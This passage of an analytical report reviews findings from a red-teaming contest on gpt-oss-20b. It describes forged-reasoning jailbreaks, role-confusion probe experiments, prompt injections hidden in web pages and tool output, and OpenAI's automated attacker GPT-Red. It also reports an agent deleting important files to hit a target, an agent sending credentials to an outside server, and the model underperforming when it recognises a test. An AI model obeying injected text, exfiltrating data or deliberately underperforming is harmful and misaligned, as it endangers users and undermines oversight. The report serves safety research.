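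To find the cause, Chen and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. They first fed its own earlier reasoning back to it as user input and found that its next-word predictions exactly matched those in the original run. This is expected, because a language model given the same tokens always computes the same predictions, but it illustrates that nothing in the text stream records who wrote a token. In a more informative experiment, they copied internal activity from the reasoning of a refusing run into a complying run. The outcome flipped for all 50 prompts, which is good evidence that the reasoning controls the decision. Forged reasoning also changed the model's conclusions on 80% of a set of factual questions, so the mechanism isn't specific to safety.

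*Strong but Brittle* includes tests on models that did not exist in August 2025, so the contest judges cannot have seen all of its evidence.

Forged reasoning appears in several of these reports, including Ye and Cui's. Lin and colleagues found that orderly reasoning suited to a harmless request could lead the model to comply with a harmful one. They call this a "reasoning procedure mirage" and report a success rate of 55.3%, against 28.4% for the rebuilt Chicago attack, though the comparison depends on how well that attack was rebuilt. Roe and colleagues' findings may help explain why such imitation works. Under one version of their attack, about 75% of refusals mentioned the model's "policy", compared with about 30% of the cases in which it complied. The model's safety reasoning follows a set pattern, which anyone can read in the open chain of thought and imitate. In some successful attacks,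 the model even invented a policy that permitted the request.

The chain of thought can also fail without producing a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b sometimes repeats the same sentences forever, which they call a "reasoning blackhole". This happened with 162 of 200 prompts (81%) under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. The team's other tests normally chose tokens partly at random, and a person running the model with ordinary settings should expect fewer loops. The researchers suspect that safety training left the model with too few ways to reason about a refusal, and their plots show its attention narrowing to the most recent words as the loop begins. The main danger is wasted computing time, which an attacker could cause on purpose.

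### Failures that appear when the model acts as an agent

Wicaksono and colleagues built a sales assistant for a merchant on Shopify, a platform for online shops. It had six agents: one spoke to the user, one managed the final report, and four specialists analysed revenue, products, orders and strategy. The agents could run Python code, search the web and consult stored documents. Four questions from a user led to 29 calls to the model. The team's own tool, AgentSeer, recorded the model's full input at each call, so the researchers had 29 realistic situations in which to insert an attack.

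They first tested the model by itself. An attacking model rewrote each of the 38 refused requests over four rounds, using gpt-oss-20b's replies to improve the next attempt. It succeeded with 15 of them. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be about 26% to 55%. Nine successes used role-play and six used claims of authority.

The team then inserted those 15 successful prompts into the 29 situations. When sent as a user message, the prompts worked 57% of the time on average, with rates from 13% to 87% depending on the situation. Wicaksono and colleagues conclude that attacks on a model don't transfer reliably to an agent built on it. That may be true, but the team doesn't report retesting the prompts on the standalone model. Each prompt was included because it had worked at least once, and some would probably have failed on a second try there too. It's therefore unclear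 how much of the drop from 100% to 57% comes from the agent setting.

For the reverse test, the researchers took 15 of the 23 requests that had resisted the first attack and ran new attacks on them in all 29 situations. The success rate averaged 46% where the model was calling a tool and 37% elsewhere. The paper describes this nine-point gap as 24% higher vulnerability, which is correct as a ratio. The agent attacks had five rounds of rewriting instead of four, and the researchers again did not repeat the attack on the standalone model. Still, the first attack had failed completely on these requests, and the new attack did about as well on them as the first had done on the full set. One extra round is unlikely to account for all of that. Some weaknesses do seem to depend on the agent setting, though the evidence doesn't establish how many.

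Holistic AI's announcement makes stronger claims than the paper does. It describes an attack that succeeded 67% of the time in the agent and "failed entirely" against the model in isolation. But the researchers had chosen these requests because they had failed in isolation, and 67%, the rate for handing work to the strategy specialist, was the highest for any tool they examined. The lowest rate they mention, 27%, was for handing work to the order specialist, so delegation as such can't be the cause. The announcement also credits "cross-model validation", but the paper has only one target model and one assistant.

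The agents that Lin and colleagues tested deleted important files without any attacker involved. The team gave the model ten files, three of them important, and asked it to do its best to delete 90% of them while sparing the important ones. It could not do both, because only seven files were safe to delete. When the important files came first in alphabetical order, the model deleted one of them in one run out of ten. When they came last, it deleted all ten files every time. With the names shuffled, it deleted at least one important file in every run. These three rates average 70%, the figure in the report's summary, so that figure depends on how often the important files come first.

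Lin and colleagues attribute the deletions to "quant fever", a fixation on numerical targets. As evidence, they say the risky behaviour disappeared when they asked the model to delete "most" of the files, but they give no rate for that version. The effect of file order suggests another cause. When the important files came last, the model read fewer than four files on average before deleting all ten. It may have looked at a few unimportant files and assumed the rest were similar. Either way, the failure is worrying because the user's request was innocent and the deleted files may be impossible to recover.

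In their other agent finding, an attacker divides a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. gpt-oss-20b deleted a user's files in 8 of 10 runs and published a private key (a secret login credential) in 7 of 10. It refused the last step in the simplest version of the attack, so it has some ability to detect where a series of steps is leading. Ten runs are enough to show that the failure happens but too few to estimate precisely how often, because 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

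### Confusion over whose instructions count

OpenAI's published tests of conflicting instructions did not include hostile text in a tool's output, but Wicaksono and colleagues ran something close to that test. The same 15 prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages, 42% as messages from the model itself and 40% as tool output. These rates follow the order of the three roles in the instruction hierarchy, but 40% is still high for the lowest-ranking source. The comparison is limited because the team tried tool output only in situations where the model was calling a tool. The prompts also asked for harmful content, so the result is better evidence about jailbreaks arriving by an unusual route than about third parties taking over a user's task.

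Durner also reports that the model follows the hierarchy poorly. He traces some of its lapses to sociopragmatics, or how tone and social relationship affect people's understanding of a request. According to an earlier theory, the cause was the identity a user claims.

Lin and colleagues wrote requests that fell under two conflicting policies, one permitting an answer and one forbidding it. They call the result "Schrodinger's compliance", because the outcome is uncertain until the answer appears. According to the report's summary, the attack raised the jailbreak rate from 3.3% to 44.4% across 90 requests. Rewording the requests without any policy conflict had already raised the rate to 20%, so the conflict added about 24 points. The attack needs no access to Harmony or the chain of thought, so an ordinary user of a hosted copy could attempt it.

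Other entrants claimed to have found problems with authority, but the severity scores they gave their own findings don't help in judging those claims. Unit420's *GPT-OSS-20B Red-Teaming Submission* gives "authority override" a severity of 9, "role confusion" and "progressive escalation" 8, and "technical obfuscation" 7. Inuwa-Dutse gave his Hausa findings an 8. Entrants had an incentive to give high scores, and if almost everybody awards 7 to 9, readers can't use the scores to tell a serious weakness from a minor one. The scores also measure how bad the harm would be if an attack worked, but they don't measure how often it works.

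### Results that changed between tests

The judges praised Durner's work on the model's tendency to behave differently, and sometimes to perform below its ability, when it appears to recognise a test. He also found that results were "highly inconsistent" between companies hosting the model and between individual runs, and concluded that it is hard to make firm claims about gpt-oss.

Part of his own entry had to change after the contest. Durner had tested a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. He wanted to know how a change in conditions affected the share of requests that the model did not refuse. His Kaggle writeup measured the change from the wrong baseline, and this reversed its sign in the chart. Suppose that the model failed to refuse 40% of requests under the new conditions. Against a baseline of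 30% that is a rise of ten points, but if the correct baseline was 50% it is a fall of ten points. (These numbers are invented.)

Durner disclosed the error and said his longer report would restore the right baseline. He had also found that his original RAG prompt leaked information in response to more innocuous attempts, so he hardened it and had GPT-5-mini grade the new results. Statistical tests, which he chose with help from GPT-5, led him to drop some findings that had looked significant to him. His honourable mention rested mainly on other work, but the entry the judges chose contained a result in the wrong direction, so an award in this contest does not mean that every number was verified.

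Other teams saw the same instability. When Wicaksono and colleagues replayed successful agent attacks in the same situations, the attacks lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness. In one situation, the success rate fell from 67% to 20%. Some of this drop is chance, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had succeeded, and an attack that succeeded by luck will often fail the next time. Allowing several attempts recovered part of the loss, as expected if chance played a part. Roe and colleagues describe a request that the model correctly identified as help with a cyberattack and refused. The model judged a slightly reworded version to be allowed and granted it.

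Because the model's responses can vary between attempts, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model is safe, and a jailbreak that works once may not work reliably. An attacker with a downloaded copy can retry at almost no expense, so the success rate over many attempts matters more than the rate on the first.

### How the reports compare with OpenAI's nine topics

| Official topic | Evidence in the published reports |
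|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No direct case. The file deletions are similar, since the model served a number at the expense of the user's purpose |
| Deception | No measured case |
| Hidden motivations | None |
| Sabotage | None. The model destroyed files, but nothing suggests that it meant to do harm |
| Inappropriate tool use | Important files lost in 21 of 30 runs; all files deleted in 8 of 10 runs under attack |
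| Data exfiltration | Private key published in 7 of 10 runs; Durner's leaks of retrieved text |
| Sandbagging | Durner's entry |
| Evaluation awareness | Durner's entry |
| Chain-of-thought issues | By far the most evidence, nearly all of it about forged or looping reasoning |

The evidence is thinnest for deception, hidden motivations and sabotage, which are hard to prove. The chain-of-thought row also needs qualifying, because these reports barely address whether the model's reasoning leaves out what led to its answer. Roe and colleagues give one example, in which the reasoning ended with a decision to comply but the answer was a refusal.

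These teams mostly reported what an attacker could make the model do, although OpenAI had mostly asked how it might misbehave on its own. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions can limit what a red-teaming exercise finds, but the available tools seem to have mattered at least as much here. A team studying jailbreaks could download hundreds of harmful requests, along with automated tools for attacking the model and grading its responses, and measure a success rate within days. A team studying hidden motivations had no such tools and would have had to spend much of its three weeks designing a test.

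The gaps in the table are not evidence that gpt-oss-20b is free of these faults. Other teams may have searched for deception or sabotage and found nothing. That result would be useful to know, but the contest paid for weaknesses, so they had no reason to report it.

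## What did the forged-reasoning entry show?

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, two independent researchers, built their Kaggle entry around forged reasoning. According to Durner, the entry already included a classifier that read the model's internal activity and grouped the forged reasoning with the model's real reasoning. The attack also worked on the closed o4-mini. Ye and Cui then expanded the work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that tries to explain why the attack succeeds. In a 2026 plain-language article of the same title, the three write that they won the contest, which presumably means one of the ten equal prizes.

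gpt-oss-20b is supposed to tell who is speaking from Harmony's role labels. Ye and colleagues argue that it goes mostly by how the text sounds, and they call this role confusion. Text that resembles the model's reasoning gains the trust that the model gives to its reasoning, even if it arrived in a user's message or on a web page. Developers can't simply train that trust away, because a model that re-examined each of its conclusions would gain little from having reasoned.

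*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) had already shown that faked thoughts could make commercial reasoning models skip checking whether a request was justified. Roe and colleagues described their own forged-reasoning attack on gpt-oss-20b while the contest was running, and it is disputed who found the attack first. Ye's team added a way to measure which source the model assigns to a piece of text, and an experiment that separated the style of forged reasoning from its argument. Earlier studies had found that moving an instruction from one role to another often made no difference to a model's output, but they didn't show whether the model had lost track of the source or had recognized it and ignored it.

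### How a role probe works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads this list. For each role it multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and it then converts the totals into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the token's activations, w_r and b_r are the weights and constant for role r, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. If a token's totals were 2 for reasoning, 0 for user and 0 for assistant, the probe would assign a probability of 79% to reasoning and about 11% to each of the others. Researchers keep probes this simple so that they can't compute much themselves. If a probe succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

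A probe trained on real conversations could score well just by spotting question marks, because text labelled as the user's usually contains questions and requests, while text labelled as reasoning reads like reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. One snippet in their article, "Beginners BBQ Class!", has no natural role. Since the words were identical under all five labels, the probe could only learn how a label affects the activations of the words after it. The team left out the activations of the labels themselves. They also padded the sequences with random filler, because a model's answer normally comes after its reasoning and the probe might otherwise have learned to recognise late positions.

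A reasoning score of 79% for a passage means that the probe assigned, on average across the passage's tokens, a 79% probability that the text was under the reasoning label. It doesn't mean that 79% of attacks worked, or that the model would report being 79% sure if asked. Because the probe has no "none of these" option, its probabilities for the roles add up to 100% even when the text resembles none of them.

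The researchers first checked the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes, which gpt-oss-20b had generated in the usual way. With correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's, the reasoning again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Although the probe had learned only the effect of labels, it responded to the style of the writing, even when the label conflicted with it.

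One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the team ran a larger test using 200 conversations and four open-weight models. This time they relabelled real users' messages as tool output, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a hidden command.

| Model | User score, correctly labelled | User score, labelled as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
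| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The false label lowered the score by 3 to 12 points, so labels have some effect. If the models had relied on the labels alone, the right-hand column would have been near zero.

Position had a similar effect on the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the very beginning of a conversation scored close to 100% as system text whatever its label, while a properly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The team also collected 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the two role scores, measured before the model had written anything, predicted which instruction it would follow, with an AUC of 0.74. (AUC measures how well a score sorts cases into two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Text length alone had an AUC of 0.59. This may partly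 explain gpt-oss-20b's poor result in OpenAI's hijacking test.

### The jailbreak and agent tests

For the jailbreak test, Ye and colleagues tried the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark on six OpenAI models, the two gpt-oss models and four closed ones, all at maximum reasoning effort. Each attack was a single message with no second attempt. Requests without forged reasoning succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the average success rate was about 60%, and the rate for gpt-oss-20b exceeded 80%. That is more striking than the similar figure from Roe and colleagues, because they allowed eight wordings per request.

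The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the forged reasoning and judged most of the results, which is not ideal. The team took its rates for older jailbreaks from OpenAI's documents, so it didn't compare the old and new attacks under the same conditions. It also had to adjust the prompts for gpt-oss-20b and one closed model, which sometimes reasoned in endless loops, the fault Lin and colleagues had reported.

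The agent test put the attack in the output of a tool. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of login credentials to an outside server. The researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages, one with the command alone and one with forged reasoning added. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the other models. With forged reasoning, the rate was between 56% and 70% for every model. An attempt to send the file counted as a success even if the upload failed, which is sensible for measuring the model's behaviour but overstates how many files would have leaked. In one transcript, the agent sent the file even though the user had explicitly warned it about malicious commands in the page.

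Two further experiments tested what made the forged reasoning effective. The first replaced its justification for complying with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The success rate hardly changed, at 60% compared with 63% for the original justification. If the model had been weighing the argument as a stranger's claim, the absurd version should have succeeded much less often.

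In the second experiment, a language model rewrote each piece of forged reasoning in ordinary prose, with instructions to keep the content. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, although a person would say the two versions made the same case. When the team changed one kind of stylistic feature at a time, success fell to between 26% and 58%, so no single feature accounted for the whole effect.

The probe results for gpt-oss-20b matched this. Forged reasoning scored 79% as the model's own reasoning and 3% as user text, although all of it was in the user's message. The model's real reasoning scored 68%. A forgery can outscore real reasoning because it packs in the typical features more densely. The forgery's reasoning score also started low and climbed through the passage. After the rewriting, its reasoning score fell to 29% and its user score rose to 63%.

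Some of the paper's numbers don't agree. The table of single stylistic features gives gpt-oss-20b's success rate before any rewriting as 61%, but the jailbreak test put it above 80%. The 61% is most likely the average over all six models, mistakenly used in a table about one. If so, the drops from changing single features are larger than they look. The same table gives the fully rewritten text a reasoning score of 20%, not the 29% given elsewhere. Both discrepancies are far too small to explain the main result, a fall of about 50 points.

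### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

Ye and colleagues claim that a text's style leads the model to assign it the wrong role, and that the wrong role leads the model to comply. The rewriting experiment supports a link from style to compliance. The rewriting was meant to change the style but not the argument, and attack success collapsed on all six models. Rewriting changes several things at once, including vocabulary, repetition and sentence structure, so "style" here means everything the rewriting altered.

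It is harder to show that role confusion caused the failures. The team sorted 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the probe's reasoning score, and the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. But the 626 attempts are 313 requests counted twice, once with the characteristic style and once without. If the probe could do nothing but tell the two versions apart, the lowest group would contain only rewritten text and succeed about 10% of the time, while the highest would contain only styled text and succeed at the model's usual rate of over 80%. Those rates are close to the observed ones. The steep rise is therefore consistent both with role confusion causing the failures and with the score merely being correlated with the actual cause.

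Mogford, in *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But among texts of the same style, the probe's score no longer predicted whether an attack succeeded. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and rewritten text also lay outside the directions that the probe reads. Both results suggest that the probe may measure something that accompanies successful attacks without causing them. They come from only 16 harmful requests, too few to reveal a modest relationship.

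Mogford then tried to settle the question by changing the model's activations and leaving the text alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction, a technique called steering, changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. This did not amount to a refutation, because a control also failed. Steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks should have changed the outcome if anything could, but it had little effect. Replacing long stretches of the styled version's activations with those from the rewritten version had a larger effect, cutting attack success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it as much. Mogford concluded that the question was still open.

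Ye, replying under the name charlescye, accepted much of this. He wrote that the probe's directions are measurements taken downstream of the model's real role feature, and that steering along them had not worked reliably for his team either. He also agreed that the rewriting experiment is hard to interpret because it changes so much. He based the causal argument on a different experiment.

In that experiment, the researchers placed the same hidden command in 212 framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user and others that it came from a tool or someone else. They ran 1,000 attempts on a gpt-oss-20b agent and measured the user score of the command's own words. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score. So a plain statement about who was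 speaking, which anyone can write, shifted the model's internal activity.

The score also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role, a check that the 626 attempts lack. In the paper's regression, a ten-point rise in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20% chance of success to 31%.

Ye then borrows a method from economics, where researchers often can't manipulate a cause directly and instead manipulate something that influences it. The command stayed the same and the score came before the response, so the response can't have caused the score. A hidden third factor would have to vary with the true labels, change with false claims about the speaker and also affect compliance. Ye thinks anything that does all three is role perception or part of it. The argument is good but not conclusive, because it assumes that a framing affects the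 outcome only through the role the model assigns. A framing might also make a command stand out from the surrounding page or look more like something to carry out.

Later evidence favours Ye on this point. *steering role confusion*, a project from a July 2026 programme of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (which had also supported Ye's paper), compared gpt-oss-20b's activations for the same command when the page attributed it to a user and when it attributed it to a tool. The project used the difference between the two averages as a new steering direction. With the text unchanged and 50 trials at each strength, adding more of this direction raised the attack's success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 80%, and steering the opposite way brought it back down to almost nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that the model's internal representation of who is speaking affects whether it obeys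 ordinary commands hidden in web pages. The project didn't attempt the same test for forged reasoning, where the available directions come from rewritten text and so include everything else that the rewriting changed. Ye and Cui's explanation of their contest entry is therefore plausible, but its middle step remains unproven.

### What needed open weights

An outsider with nothing but a text box could have carried out about half of this work.

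| Step | Access required | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test | Send text and read the answer | Two open, four closed |
| Agent test | Place text where the agent will read it | Two open, four closed |
| Absurd reasons and rewritten style | Send text and read the answer | Two open, four closed |
| Role scores for user-style text | Read activations | Four open |
| Role scores for forged reasoning; predicting success | Read activations | gpt-oss-20b |
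| Steering and transplanting | Read and change activations | gpt-oss-20b |

The attack does not require access to a model's weights, so the team could try it on closed models. The open model's readable chain of thought could still help in attacking closed models, since Ye and colleagues report that reasoning styles were similar across several model families.

The evidence for the explanation, by contrast, comes entirely from open models. Ye and colleagues probed four, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work. The comparison of forged with genuine reasoning, the 626 attempts and the 1,000 agent attacks all come from gpt-oss-20b alone. In their article, Ye and colleagues mention that a linear probe can tell this model's roles apart unusually easily. Every model they examined separated user from assistant text well, but fewer had a distinct region for reasoning.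 The finding that forged reasoning scores higher than genuine reasoning therefore comes from a model well suited to the method, and it may not be measurable in the same way in other models.

Other researchers have begun applying the method to more models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained role probes for a Qwen and a Gemma model, again using the same text under different labels, and measured how much untrusted text registered as system text. The AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, better than chance but well short of reliable detection. The work is explicitly exploratory.

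The experiments support the conclusion that the models Ye and colleagues probed are bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, went further than this evidence when he wrote that the paper confirms that models cannot make the distinction (Willison, 2026). The paper lists as an open question whether a different design or training method could keep the roles apart internally.

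A model can resist an injected command because it identifies the text as coming from a source with no authority, or because it has learned to recognise that type of attack. The second defence fails when an attacker finds a new wording. Ye and colleagues write that the strongest closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but they suspect that these models have learned to discount any text that sounds like reasoning, including their own. If so, a model's chain of thought becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do next. A role probe could help test this, but only the companies that hold the models' weights can run one.

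## What did OpenAI do with the results?

In its launch post of 5 August 2025, OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest, along with an open evaluation dataset built from findings it had validated. An evaluation dataset is a set of test cases with a way of marking the answers. Anyone training or choosing a model could have used this one to check for the weaknesses that entrants had found in gpt-oss-20b.

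OpenAI may not have promised a report or a dataset on the Kaggle page. *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a participant's summary of the page, gives the aim as helping to shape future alignment tools and safety benchmarks for the open-source community. It mentions neither a report nor a dataset, but the participant may have left them out.

Fourteen months after the launch, web searches turn up neither the report nor the dataset. This is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because it may have published them under titles that don't mention the contest. But the point was to help the wider community, and a developer looking for either today would probably not find it.

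The contest rules should have made a dataset fairly easy to build. Every finding arrived in the same file format, and the top mark for reproducibility required a program that automatically demonstrated the weakness in several variations, which is most of what an evaluation needs. Validating the findings would take the most work. If one person needed half a day to rerun and check each finding, the 3,000 findings that 600 full entries could contain would take six or seven years. The 20 or so entries that won a prize or an honourable mention could contain at most 100 findings, which would take about ten weeks.

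Safety is another possible reason to hold a dataset back, since it would contain working attacks on a model that nobody can withdraw. But entrants had to keep their files private only until the deadline, and several have since published their attacks. Withholding the official dataset would therefore protect people only from the findings that entrants haven't published.

### The workshop and the judges

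OpenAI named winners, and the workshop took place in October 2025. D. Sculley and Samuel Marks, both judges, gave the opening talks. Durner recalls that some of the fifteen teams presenting joined on a workday morning in America, and others in the evening in Europe or India. His own talk briefly covered his main results, with small updates since the deadline.

People at OpenAI saw the findings, because three of the seven judges worked there: Sculley, Jason Wolfe and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders. The other four judges were Marks at Anthropic, Joseph Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn at the testing organisation Apollo Research, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The findings may have influenced the judges' work in ways that aren't publicly documented.

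Most of the public material comes from the entrants. Lin and colleagues, for example, published their contest write-up as a paper with minor revisions. An official report could have added information that no entrant has, such as which findings the judges could reproduce, how many teams found the same weakness, and what the other 580 or so entries contained.

### No sign of a repaired gpt-oss

OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 29 October 2025, about three weeks after the workshop. It made them by training the original gpt-oss models further to read a content policy and label text according to it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the new models doesn't mention the contest, and three weeks was probably too short to act on the findings.

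The document still helps to check whether OpenAI had changed gpt-oss itself. Its baseline scores for the original models match the August model card to three decimal places on the jailbreak and instruction-hierarchy tests, so OpenAI still treated the August models as the current ones in late October. OpenAI's online model card is also still dated 5 August 2025. Neither document would necessarily record a later revision of the weights, so one remains possible.

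The smaller safeguard model was worse than gpt-oss-20b at prioritizing system messages over user messages. On the hijacking test, attacks succeeded about 49% of the time, compared with 36% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI writes that more research is needed to understand the decline. The scores are less alarming because the tests used a chat setting, and OpenAI recommends these models only for labelling content, not for chatting with users. But a moderation model reads text from strangers, some of whom want it to misjudge what they wrote, and the chat tests don't measure how well it resists them.

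OpenAI also publishes system cards, which are safety reports, with its closed models. Credit to the contest could appear there too.

### Four ways to use a finding

A company can act on a reported weakness without fixing the model in which someone found it. The table uses forged reasoning as its example and mentions GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026.

| Use | What it would involve | Who benefits | Public evidence |
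|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Telling people who run gpt-oss-20b that text in the style of its reasoning can mislead it | People running gpt-oss-20b | Entrants' own papers and posts |
| Testing | Adding forged reasoning to the checks a model takes before release | Users of later models | OpenAI has such a test, built from GPT-Red's attacks |
| Training | Rewarding a later model for ignoring forged reasoning | Users of later models | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way, using GPT-Red's attacks |
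| Safeguards | Adding a filter or monitor around the model | Users of whichever product has it | OpenAI reports patches to its agents, prompted by its own automated attacks |

The last row refers to work on Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections against a browser agent. The attacker learned from its successes and failures, and it could test a draft attack in a simulator before finalizing it. OpenAI writes that such discoveries lead to "concrete patches".

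There is good evidence that OpenAI tests and trains its models against the sort of attack that Ye and Cui submitted, but none that the contest prompted it to. Weedon had asked whether the reported findings would lead to changes or only to documentation. On the public record, the entrants documented the findings themselves, and OpenAI made its changes through a separate programme. Training GPT-5.6 against forged reasoning protects OpenAI's customers but not people running gpt-oss-20b at home, who have to rely on the entrants' warnings.

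### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training method as self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing with each other. (Eric Wallace also led OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss.) Suppose that a defender has to summarise a user's calendar. One round of training would go roughly like this:

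1. The training software picks one place where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the description of a calendar event, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a folder.
2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original description. It drafts a replacement, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, with no reward, if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't reach.
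4. The defender meets the final version in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the folder disappears, and the defender earns one if it resists and still summarises the calendar.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models according to their rewards.

The defender has to finish its task because a model could otherwise learn to resist attacks by doing nothing. OpenAI also needed several defenders, because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

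The tasks included browsing, email, calendars and programming, as well as direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system or developer message. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model used. Wallace and colleagues believe this is the largest published safety training run.

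OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers measured how often each attack worked over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded one dataset from each type of task, and all agent programming tasks, from training. Testing on the held-out attacks and tasks is harder than repeating the training examples, although GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both halves.

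Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to previous models. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's 15 July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Automated findings need validation too. One of OpenAI's attackers faced a defender whose instructions banned Unicode symbols, and it asked for a reply in Chinese. Any such reply would fail the automatic check, so the attacker could win without getting the defender to do anything harmful. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

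OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real target, a vending machine in its office run by an agent called Vendy. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator to the real agent. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order something worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reports that it disclosed the weaknesses and that tests of new safeguards are under way. Web searches found no comparable account of what happened to a contest finding after the judges read it.

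GPT-Red also covers only part of what the contest found. Wallace and colleagues write that it has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-message attacks and images. Most of the published contest reports were about jailbreaks. GPT-Red is rewarded for attacking, so it isn't trained to find failures that happen without an attacker, such as gpt-oss-20b deleting important files in Lin and colleagues' tests. OpenAI would need other methods to find those.

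### Who found forged reasoning first?

Ye and Cui submitted their entry by the 26 August 2025 deadline, and Durner described it on his blog that October. Their later paper with Hadfield-Menell was attracting public attention by 22 June 2026, when Willison recommended the plain-language article by Ye and colleagues.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-Red and credited an early version with finding a "novel class" of attacks called fake chain of thought. The attack was very similar to Ye and Cui's, but OpenAI mentioned neither them nor the contest. MIT Technology Review's exclusive on the model, *Meet GPT-Red*, also reported OpenAI's claim that its researchers had not seen this type of attack before.

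The contest winners then contacted the magazine and pointed to their own work. When the magazine asked OpenAI about this, the company replied that GPT-Red had found its attack before the winners first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the contest. OpenAI also updated its paper, where a footnote now describes the attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery and cites Ye and colleagues' 2026 paper as concurrent work. The footnote leaves out that their work began as an entry in OpenAI's own contest a year earlier.

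OpenAI's reply doesn't settle who was first. MIT Technology Review gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery and doesn't identify the blog post. If the post came out after the contest entry, OpenAI's statement could be true even if Ye and Cui were first. The entry is a fairer point of comparison than the post, because OpenAI's judges could read it from late August 2025 and, under the contest rules, the times of edits to the files would matter for priority.

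The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's researchers told the magazine that they had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, so some version may have existed before the contest began. But OpenAI also writes that it trained its series of increasingly strong attackers over the six months before July 2026. In the experiments that Wallace and colleagues describe, forged reasoning tended to appear late in training, after simpler attacks, so a weak early version is less likely to have discovered it, though it could well have. Ye and Cui have the better-documented claim, and OpenAI could strengthen its own by publishing a dated training log.

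Ye and colleagues also call their attack novel, although Kuo and colleagues had published a related one before the contest. Several groups developed similar attacks, so who was first matters little for defending against them.

I would guess that OpenAI discovered the attack independently, because an attacker that is rewarded for anything that works has a good chance of trying to imitate the defender's reasoning sooner or later. None of the three OpenAI judges is an author of the GPT-Red paper or named in its acknowledgments, which is mild evidence that the entry didn't pass from one group to the other. However, GPT-Red and its predecessors are language models, and their training data could have included public descriptions of the attack. OpenAI has also started asking GPT-Red for variations on attacks that people invented, though it doesn't say that it did so in this case.

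If GPT-Red found the weakness independently, the finding is stronger, because two people studying how models recognise roles and a large automated search reached it by very different methods. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to gpt-oss-20b or an artefact of one team's grading. Even if GPT-Red picked up the idea from the entry, its success against OpenAI's other models would still count as a replication.

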